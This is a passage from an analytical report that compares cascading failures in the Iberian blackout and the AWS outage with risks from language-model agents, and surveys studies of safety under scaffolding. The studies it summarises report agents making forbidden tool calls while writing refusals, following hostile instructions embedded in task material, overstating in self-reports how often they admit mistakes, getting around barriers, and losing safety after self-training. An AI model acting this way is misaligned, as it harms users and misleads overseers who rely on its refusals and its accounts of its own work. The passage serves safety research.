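When a generator disconnects from a power grid, the voltage can rise for everything still connected. Grid voltage depends partly on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Many generators absorb some of this surplus while they are connected, so the voltage rises further when they disconnect, which can cause more generators to disconnect.

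How much the losses grow depends heavily on the disconnection thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that every 1,000 megawatts of lost generation raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts, and that every extra kilovolt disconnects another 600 megawatts. The loop gain is then 1.2, and an initial loss of 500 megawatts grows to a total of more than 25,000 by the fourteenth round. If the thresholds were more spread out, so that each kilovolt disconnected only 300 megawatts, the gain would be 0.6 and the total would level off at 1,250 megawatts.

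#### Defences against the wrong failure

Voltage control should have broken this loop by absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rose. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel found that the immediate causes of the blackout were rapid voltage increases and cascading disconnections. The underlying causes included gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and oscillations on the grid. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* lists at least 15 factors.

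Another defence, load shedding, did start in both countries at about 12:33:19, but it was designed for a different problem. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and load shedding automatically disconnects some customers to restore the balance. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that load shedding could not stop the blackout because the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers usually makes high voltage worse.

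Two seconds later, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected. Less than five seconds had passed since an early loss of generation at 12:33:16.8, too little time for any operator to diagnose the problem and respond. The cascade ended when the whole system had shut down.

#### Whether the generators met their specifications

Probably only some of the generators met their specifications. Manufacturers' data showed that many solar inverters disconnected because of overvoltage. Small solar installations could be exposed to high voltage even when the main transmission grid was within its limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. An inverter that disconnects in those conditions may be protecting itself as intended.

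T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* says the final report also recommends stricter adherence to disconnection and protection settings. The recommendation suggests that some equipment did not follow its required settings. An interim report in October 2025 could not explain two of the early generation losses. During one of them, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was 435.4 kilovolts, but Modern Power Systems notes that the loss may already have affected that measurement. The evidence therefore does not show how much of the cascade would have happened if every generator had followed the rules.

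In an early account, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), attributed the blackout to several circumstances that together far exceeded the N-1 criterion, a standard rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one element. The company had an interest in this explanation because it was responsible for running the system. Still, the criterion does have an important gap, because a grid that can survive the loss of any one generator can still fail if one loss causes the next. Red Eléctrica recommended that all types of generation help control voltage dynamically, adjusting as it changes.

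### The Amazon Web Services outage, October 2025

Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when customers of the company's data centres in northern Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on.

Programs find the DynamoDB database through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, so it updates them automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each pick up the latest plan and apply it to the records. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails.

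Two Enactors, which we can call A and B, caused the failure together:

1. A picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in force, which it was.
2. A ran into unusually long delays and kept retrying. In the meantime, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. B picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to all the records.
4. A finally reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, so nothing prevented this.
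5. B ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted A's plan, which was now in force.

The main record was now empty, so programs that looked up DynamoDB found no address. By deleting the active plan, the Enactors had also left the system in an inconsistent state, and none of them could apply another plan.

Checking the plan's age again immediately before changing each record could have prevented the failure. Running three Enactors protected AWS against one of them breaking down, but because all three changed the same records, it also allowed two of them to interfere with each other.

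Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began. Some of the company's internal tools had also lost access to DynamoDB, and engineers had to repair them before making further progress.

Each Enactor followed its procedure, including the age check, the retries and the clean-up. AWS describes the fault as a latent defect in the system that manages the records. Testing one Enactor by itself would not have revealed the defect, because it would have had no competing Enactor to overwrite. The outage is therefore a good example of what Leveson calls a component interaction accident.

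#### Two further loops during the recovery

The disruption continued after the database was restored. AWS uses a manager program to keep track of its physical servers, and the manager must regularly renew a lease, a temporary claim, on each one. During the outage many leases expired. When the database returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished. It then queued more attempts and made no progress.

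An invented example shows how a queue can get stuck like this. Suppose that a manager handles 1,000 requests a minute, in the order they arrive, and that a request is useless after five minutes. If 12,000 arrive at once, the first 5,000 succeed. The other 7,000 expire, and their replacements join the queue behind them. The manager spends the next seven minutes on expired requests, and by then the replacements have expired too. This can repeat indefinitely. Emptying the queue breaks the cycle because new requests then reach the front in time.

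AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. The manager had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

The next loop involved a safety mechanism that checks the health of the machines distributing AWS's network traffic and automatically takes unhealthy ones out of service. New servers were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so some healthy machines failed the check. The system removed these machines, then restored them when they passed the next check. These repeated changes added load that slowed the health-check system, which triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers stopped it at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal.

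The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began, although a few systems took longer to recover. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them. It also announced a limit on how quickly health-check failures could remove capacity.

### What the failures have in common

In all four cases, a measurement was bad or missing, an action was repeated, there was no effective independent stop, and people understood the problem too late. The measurement problems differed, however. At Milford Haven and on Flight 610, instruments gave false information. The Spanish generators may have measured their own voltage correctly, but their rule for disconnecting did not account for the effect on the rest of the grid.

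The loops also differed in gain, or how much each step amplified the next. In Spain, each disconnection could make the next more likely. MCAS and Knight Capital's router instead kept repeating their actions. Each MCAS command was limited in size, and the damage depended on how fully the pilots corrected each one.

Several of the repeated actions were protective. MCAS was meant to keep the aircraft's handling safe near a stall, the generators disconnected to avoid damage, and the health checks removed machines that seemed to be failing. Designers want such mechanisms to act quickly and without permission, so it is especially important to limit what they can do when their information is wrong.

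| Case | Bad or missing measurement | Repeated action | Why no independent stop worked | When people understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Control system indicated that a shut valve was open | Pumps kept filling a blocked vessel | Shutdown depended on operators, who kept the unit running | Not in time, amid 275 alarms in eleven minutes |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | One sensor read 21 degrees too high | At least 26 nose-down commands in the last six and a half minutes | Boeing had disabled the column cut-out for MCAS, and the pilots did not use the power switches | Not before the crash; manuals did not mention MCAS |
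| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Generators reacted only to local voltage | Generators disconnected one after another | Voltage control was inadequate, and load shedding addressed a different problem | After a cascade of about 90 seconds |
| AWS outage, 2025 | An age check had gone out of date | Retries applied an old plan, which a clean-up then deleted | All three Enactors changed the same records | After 50 minutes, with repair taking nearly two hours more |

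## Whether failures of fixed rules tell us about language models

Knight Capital's router, MCAS and Amazon's Enactors all followed fixed rules. People who expect similar failures from AI agents are therefore arguing by analogy, and the analogy holds better for some features of an agent than for others.

### The argument from earlier crashes

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain made the argument in a 2024 Atlantic article, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", and expanded on it in a Lawfare podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). The podcast's examples are the 2010 flash crash, the two Amazon booksellers and the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988 much further than its author intended. In each case somebody set up a simple program and left it running. Such programs suit the conditions they were written for, but other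 people's programs keep changing those conditions.

Zittrain thinks agents extend the danger in two ways. An owner gives an agent a goal instead of a list of steps, so the agent may choose methods nobody considered. Developers also connect agents to services that accept orders, so a model can buy a pizza or place a trade by writing text. A pricing rule can only set bad prices, but an agent can do harm wherever a person can ask for something. Zittrain adds that much of the risk arises between organisations, and that after the earlier failures "nobody owned putting the lesson into practice".

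*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional disaster in which every AI agent does its job. In July 2028 a bug disables a major internet provider, and its customers' agents start renting servers from other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the surge of requests for an attack and lock out new customers. Businesses switch to their own servers, which use so much electricity that agents at the power companies impose blackouts. Self-driving cars then stop in the road and block ambulances.

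### What carries over

Several causes of the earlier failures would remain if a language model made the decisions. An agent acts faster than people can follow, although its turns usually take seconds rather than a trading program's milliseconds. Its tools can connect it to systems whose owners don't know it exists. Its stopping condition may be missing or broken, as Power Peg's was. Its actions change what it reads next, as the mutual fund's sales in 2010 raised the trading volume that set its selling rate.

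These are features of the arrangement, so putting a better decision-maker inside it does not remove them. Zittrain is therefore right that agents can fail in the old ways. How often they do depends partly on what the model does once something starts to go wrong.

### Noticing a mistake

A model's prompt contains a record of the agent's actions, so the model can find a mistake there and correct it, or stop. Bordeebook's pricing rule could only multiply the rival's price by 1.270589, but a model with the same job might identify a million dollars as too high a price for a book about flies.

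Agents correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across desktop programs. The agents made 1,403 errors and fixed 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. One agent looking up flights typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem on the next step and was back on the airline's website three steps later.

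An error like that shows on the screen, but others, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, produce a success message. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that had changed stored data, made by agents in simulated customer service and other tasks. They restored the situation just after each error and had different models continue from there. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected the error in 21% of its runs and recovered completely, which included finishing the task, in 16%. Telling the models that an earlier action had been wrong made almost no difference for most of them. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

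The gap between 52% and 16% is partly due to stricter scoring. Some of the 129 errors also had no possible fix, and most runs continued from another model's history. When Dokme and colleagues looked only at errors with a known fix and gave the models a repair plan, the best model recovered completely in 54% of cases.

The two studies suggest that reading the record protects an agent mainly against errors that produce a visible sign. Several of the industrial accidents began without a visible sign. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and an agent would have received the same false reading as the operators. The agent might have thought to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out, but the operators might have thought of that too.

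### New kinds of mistake

Engineers can list everything a pricing rule can do, but nobody can do this for a language model. A model that spots an absurd price might also misread a customer's joke as an instruction. It might email the rival seller to propose charging the same price, which is illegal in many countries. Its mistakes can also affect the seller's accounts, messages and files if the scaffold gives it access to them.

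Unlike a pricing rule, an agent may also look for a way around a barrier. Told to earn as much as possible, it might list the book under a second account that has no price ceiling. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test got around a barrier in roughly this way, so the crashes may understate how hard an agent is to contain, even though they overstate how much it would fail to notice.

### Copies that err together

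Knight Capital's fault began on one of eight servers. But if a company runs thousands of copies of one model, they all have the same weights, so a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead many. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual case could make every agent fail at once, and that their agreement would then make the wrong answer look reliable.

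The size of this problem depends on how strongly the copies' errors are correlated. If N forecasters make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they are together worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.70, or 1.43, and in the experiments markets of five to forty copies were no more accurate than a single copy. This is bad news for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's suggestion that ten copies should have to agree before an agent acts. The test questions concerned popular misconceptions, however, which may have made the correlation unusually high.

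Mixing models helps only a little. In the same experiments, combining two model families raised the value of ten forecasters to that of a little over two. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

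How often models all fail on the same question also depends on the subject. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model tested failed on the same set of mathematics problems, about 5% of the total, but in a set of 130 graduate-level science questions there was no question that all 52 models attempting them got wrong.

A backup is less useful when its errors are correlated with those of the system it backs up, but it still helps. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same missile-defence program many times, using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed a first check on a million random tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. A single version failed 387 times on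 average, and a majority vote of three reduced that by about two thirds, to 131. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed less than once in the million tests.

People make correlated errors as well. Ron and colleagues were repeating a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs written separately by 27 people also failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Many of the agents' shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. AI differs in scale, because a company can deploy the same model in thousands of places on the same afternoon.

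Shared judgement can also steady a system. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, because the models all bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high.

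The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary in each round, claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Because the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, the experiment tested shared manipulation rather than the models' own mistakes. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike, even after accounting for their shared response to mispricing. More capable models may therefore make a market more accurate on most days but more fragile when they all receive the same bad information.

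### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write reports about loops that fail. A thermostat that takes a reading once a minute runs its loop more than half a million times a year, and nobody publishes a report on it. Studying crashes and explosions can therefore show how automated loops fail, but not how often. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the recorded cases are not representative of all loops.

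Ron and colleagues' experiment shows how much this can matter, because they counted successes as well as failures. A test counted as a failure if any of the program's 241 outputs was wrong. The failure log of an average version would list 387 failures, many caused by the same few bugs. Someone who read only that log could learn a lot about those bugs, but not that the program was right in more than 99.9% of the tests. The investigations of Knight Capital and Flight 610 have the same limitation, since the investigators had no need to count similar loops that ran safely.

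Collections of agents' mistakes have the same limitation. Dokme and colleagues chose their 129 errors from 4,568 attempts at tasks, and they warn that the set does not show how often agents err. Duan and colleagues' data are closer to a rate, with 1,202 errors in 986 desktop runs, or about 1.2 per run. But most such errors are harmless slips like the one in the address bar, so we can infer little about accidents from this figure.

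A low rate of harm would not show that the agents are safe either. If one agent run in a million causes serious harm, a thousand runs a day would produce one harmful run about every three years, and ten million runs a day would produce ten a day. If copies err together, the same average could also mean 3,650 harmful runs on a single day each year and none on the others, so months without harm would not rule out such a day.

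### When a failure would not stay small

Most of the 2010 crash reversed within the hour. Prices that fall can rise again, exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and one exchange was able to pause the whole E-mini market. Other loops may lack these protections, and a failure in a loop that lacked all three would have no obvious limit.

One is that the loop's actions are irreversible, which can happen even in ordinary software. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs step by step to find when a mistake stopped being repairable. In nine, they could identify the exact moment, and each time it was the mistaken action itself, so noticing the error afterwards could not have helped. In 14 others, the agent could still have fixed the mistake at the end of the run.

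Another condition is that nobody can halt every part of the loop. The E-mini pause worked on one market, but shares elsewhere kept falling. In the imagined 2028 cascade, the agents belong to cloud companies, power companies and private investors, and no single authority can switch them all off.

The last is that the parties are rivals, and each fears that pausing alone would let the other win. Knight Capital would gladly have stopped its router, but a company or country that expects to lose by stopping may keep its system running even after its staff understand the danger.

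None of the earlier accidents met all three conditions. Flight 610 killed 189 people, but the loop ended when the aircraft crashed. The Iberian blackout spread too quickly for anyone to stop, but engineers restored power within 16 hours.

### Flash war

Automated military escalation could meet all three. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that he fears a "flash war", in which automated forces on two sides react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. CNAS (2018), the think tank where Scharre works, notes that stock markets have circuit breakers, which stop trading when a price moves too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urges military leaders to learn from the safeguards that markets adopted after 2010. A military circuit breaker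 would be harder to build because it would have to bind both enemies.

The arithmetic is similar to the booksellers'. Suppose each side's software answers the other's last move with one 20% stronger. The loop gain is 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, so ten rounds multiply the first move by about 38. If each side's answer were 20% weaker instead, ten rounds would shrink the first move to about 1% of its original strength. But a country that relies on deterrence may not want its enemies to expect weak answers. Scharre also quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond to rivals whose machines made worse decisions but faster.

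Keeping people involved may not be enough to prevent an accidental war. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two versions of such a war. In the first, each country's detection system retaliates automatically. In the second, people monitor the system under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. A false alarm causes the same war in both, because people who must follow a fixed rule add little judgement. The essay attributes the war to the practice of deterring threats with threats, which would remain even if engineers repaired either country's system. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, likewise imagined a flash war between the United States and China in which neither side had used fully autonomous weapons.

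There is a good case against expecting this, at least for nuclear war. Missiles take time to arrive, and a government whose forces can survive a first strike gains little by responding before it has checked the warning. The pressure for speed is strongest where weapons act faster than people can decide, as in cyberattacks and short-range fighting. Automation can also give people more time by combining data from several kinds of sensors and ruling out false alarms sooner. Scharre accepts this point but notes that leaders who fear losing their missiles on the ground may still have only minutes to decide. A fast exchange of cyberattacks could also disrupt a nuclear warning system and look like preparation for a strike.

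The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced such a warning in 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done what its programmers told it to do. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, replied that a language model might take into account the stakes and the oddity of a five-missile attack, as Petrov did. That is an advantage over a fixed rule, but if both countries used similar models, the same evidence could mislead both at once.

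The historical record is of little use for judging how likely a flash war is. Since at least the 1980s, warships and air-defence units have had automatic modes that can shoot down incoming missiles. Scharre knows of a couple of accidents, including cases in 2003 when American Patriot missile systems fired on friendly forces. None of these accidents started a war, but forces have rarely used the automatic modes in combat, so there have been very few chances for that to happen.

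## Whether safety tests on a bare model predict the looped system

Crashes and blackouts are only analogies for language-model agents, but researchers can compare a bare model with an agent directly. They give the same material to a model on its own and to that model inside a scaffold. If the results match, the many existing tests of bare models also count as evidence about agents.

### The same questions with and without a scaffold

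*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) made this comparison using the February 2026 versions of six leading models. Gringras preregistered the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that nobody could choose an analysis to suit the results.

The models answered four sets of questions. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions about a short passage. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The third set mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, to test whether the model refuses only the dangerous ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In it, a user describes their own views before asking for the model's opinion.

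Each model answered every question in a single direct call and through each of three scaffolds. In the first, called ReAct, the model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues for up to five rounds. In the second, a copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the model may then revise it once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call. After excluding faulty records, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

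| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with critic (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

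Across all six models, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling two results equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Large movements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's share by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average for the five models with usable sycophancy data moved by only 0.4 points, so a developer who looked at that figure would have expected almost no change in either model.

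### How much of the loss comes from the question format

Most of the drop in scores under map-reduce came on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and BBQ. Correct answers on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. When a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras recorded 150 of these runs and found options in 75 of the original prompts, but in no more than five prompts at any given position among the later calls. Those calls therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to match their replies to options that their prompts had not included.

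Question format alone can change a safety score considerably. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ with the open-ended versions, but 9.2 lower on a test of general knowledge. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

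Gringras then put the options back into every call, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, regaining about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2 regained between 40% and 66%, and Llama 4 regained nothing. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

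A good part of the 7.3 points therefore reflects how one scaffold handled exam questions, not a change in how readily the models mislead or stereotype people. An office agent that splits up a customer's letter has no answer options to lose, but it could lose other content, such as a sentence saying that the refund has already arrived.

Whether the sub-questions mention the user's views may also explain why the sycophancy scores moved in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time. It resisted the user's view in 19% of those cases and 46% of the others. Llama 4 mentioned them only a quarter of the time, and when it left them out, it resisted far more often than when asked directly. Gringras sorted the cases after seeing the outputs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

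The wording of a scaffold's prompts can matter more than the number of times it calls the model. In a further experiment, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how sternly they told the model to check for bias. Mild instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points in every model, so the extra calls themselves did little harm. Stern instructions lowered the scores of all six models by 2.3 to 22.0 points, largely because the models began to answer "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer.

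The results for ReAct and the critic give some support to the view that a safe model stays safe in a scaffold, but only for short question-answering. The ReAct scaffold's tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text, and the model used any of them in only about a quarter of the runs Gringras had records for. It could not delete files or send payments, and no run was long enough for errors to build up.

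### Why describing a situation is not the same as being in it

Many safety tests ask a model what it would do in an imagined situation, or which of several actions is right. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that we can learn little from the answers about an agent built from the same model. They identify four differences between the model and the agent.

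A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those a working agent receives. In their example, a developer is about to replace a model. The questionnaire explains in a few sentences that the replacement will happen tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A working agent would find the news in one email, among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice.

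A questionnaire usually offers a few prepared answers, while an agent builds its own course of action from small steps that may each look harmless. An agent also sees what its action did and adapts, whereas a questionnaire ends after one reply. The internal processing differs too, because a scaffold prompts the model to plan, reason and consult stored notes, so it may reach its decision differently.

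Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence for each difference. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. Giving a model tools raised its accuracy on one set of questions about dates to 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. Models become less reliable over long exchanges, partly because earlier mistakes in the record make new ones more likely. A simple scaffold for exploring several lines of reasoning raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

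Several of these results concern ability, and a model can become much better at puzzles without becoming less safe. The more direct evidence is that models often carry out harmful requests as agents after refusing them in chat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and describe the matter as "a yet open empirical question". They allow that questionnaires may work for chat services, and could be valid for agents if shown to predict how agents behave. One way to check would be to train some models to misbehave in known ways and see whether the questionnaire identifies them.

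Models' self-reports have so far predicted their behavior poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often, and compared the answers with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation was 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. The samples were ordinary text written without a scaffold, so the self-reports were a poor guide even to the bare models' behavior.

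*AgentHabit* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents doing everyday tasks. When asked how they usually handle their own mistakes, 14 models chose open admission in 96.4% of answers, although the instructions asked for typical rather than ideal behaviour. In the recorded tasks, they openly admitted their mistakes 22.9% of the time.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A stronger kind of test makes a harmful request and checks whether the model refuses. It observes behaviour instead of asking about it, but the behaviour is still text. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat. In another, the model had tools that could place trades, open patient records or change grades, and a program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions.

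Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call, depending on the model. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate. It refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made a forbidden call on about 150 of them. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but this reflects its reluctance to use tools more than good judgement about them. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden.

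These agents had no memory or planning and did not run in a long loop, so the gap appeared as soon as the model could act. Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and found that in four of the five, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the forbidden calls, mostly because the model then called no tool.

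The tool versions of the requests named the tools, which may have encouraged the models to use them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for this by leaving the tool names out of half its prompts, and found no significant difference in five of six leading models. It also found models writing a refusal while making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a third of the models' harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A test that checks only the text would mark all of these responses as safe.

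The scaffold's instructions made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs with neutral instructions, 73% with a safety reminder and 16% when the instructions encouraged it to use tools freely. Most of the scenarios were attempts to trick the model, so these rates are far worse than ordinary users would see. But the 57-point gap between the last two conditions came from a few sentences that an application developer might write, with no change to the model itself.

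### Complete agents and different scaffolds

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested five complete scaffolds built for scientific work, using 50 plainly worded harmful chemistry requests. GPT-5.2 by itself gave harmful help in at least one of three tries on 2% of the requests. That figure rose to 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the scaffolds and to only 4% in a fourth, and it did not change in the fifth.

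The effect was smaller in later models. The scaffold that raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72% raised it by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna, but did not raise it for GPT-6-Luna. No scaffold made GPT-6-Luna more compliant with plain requests, although deliberate attacks still succeeded more often with a scaffold than without one. Developers may therefore be able to remove much of this effect through training. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the scaffolds caused it, so they cannot predict which combinations will be safe.

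A safety result for one agent may not hold for another agent built from the same model. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary tasks in which some of the material contained hostile instructions. GLM-5.2 carried out the hostile instruction in 12.6% of runs in one scaffold and 54.7% in another. It was safer than MiniMax M3 in the first scaffold but less safe in the second. In the second scaffold it also identified a specific risk in 92% of runs, so it often carried out the instruction despite identifying a risk.

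More capable models may need more of this testing, since *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold affects safety more in stronger coding models than in weaker ones. A developer also cannot rely on a standard agent test alone. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and Han (2026) ran three well-known agent-safety tests on the same 18 models, and each test ranked the models differently.

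### Agents that change themselves

All these comparisons keep the model fixed. But some agents learn as they work, so even the results of a careful test of the complete system may be out of date.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined several such agents before and after they had taught themselves. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, identifies where it recently failed and trains its own model on increasingly difficult tasks. After this training, it did worse in most risk categories of a safety test for computer-using agents. It followed some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided. SEAgent uses a small model, so the result may not apply to leading models.

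An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a separate system with a similar name, fixes software bugs and keeps written notes on strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds with a much larger model and then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Successful harmful answers rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of its attempts failed.

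This counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that overseers can keep an agent safe by reading what it stores. The notes were in plain language, but they were about fixing bugs, and a reader would probably have seen nothing wrong with them.

Notes can also mislead an agent about its purpose. Shao and colleagues gave models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each case had received. A customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with happy customers might offer a refund that nobody had requested. Across 40 such cases, more than 60% of the time, leading models chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed. The researchers wrote the records by hand to include a tempting shortcut, so the figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

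### From one step to many

Safety tests usually report how often a system fails on one task, but a loop may run hundreds. As with the forbidden proposals in Newport's argument, if steps fail independently with probability e, the chance of at least one failure in N steps is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

If e is 5%, the chance of getting through 13 steps without a failure is 0.95¹³, or 51.3%. After step 14 it is 48.8%, so failure is more likely than not. If e is 1%, this happens at step 69, and if e is 0.1%, at step 693. An agent that must get through 300 steps with no more than a 1% chance of failure needs e below about one in 30,000.

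Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Does Not Compose* why a guard that works 95% of the time on one task is inadequate for a loop that runs many. They point out that the result depends heavily on the guard's failures being independent from one task to the next.

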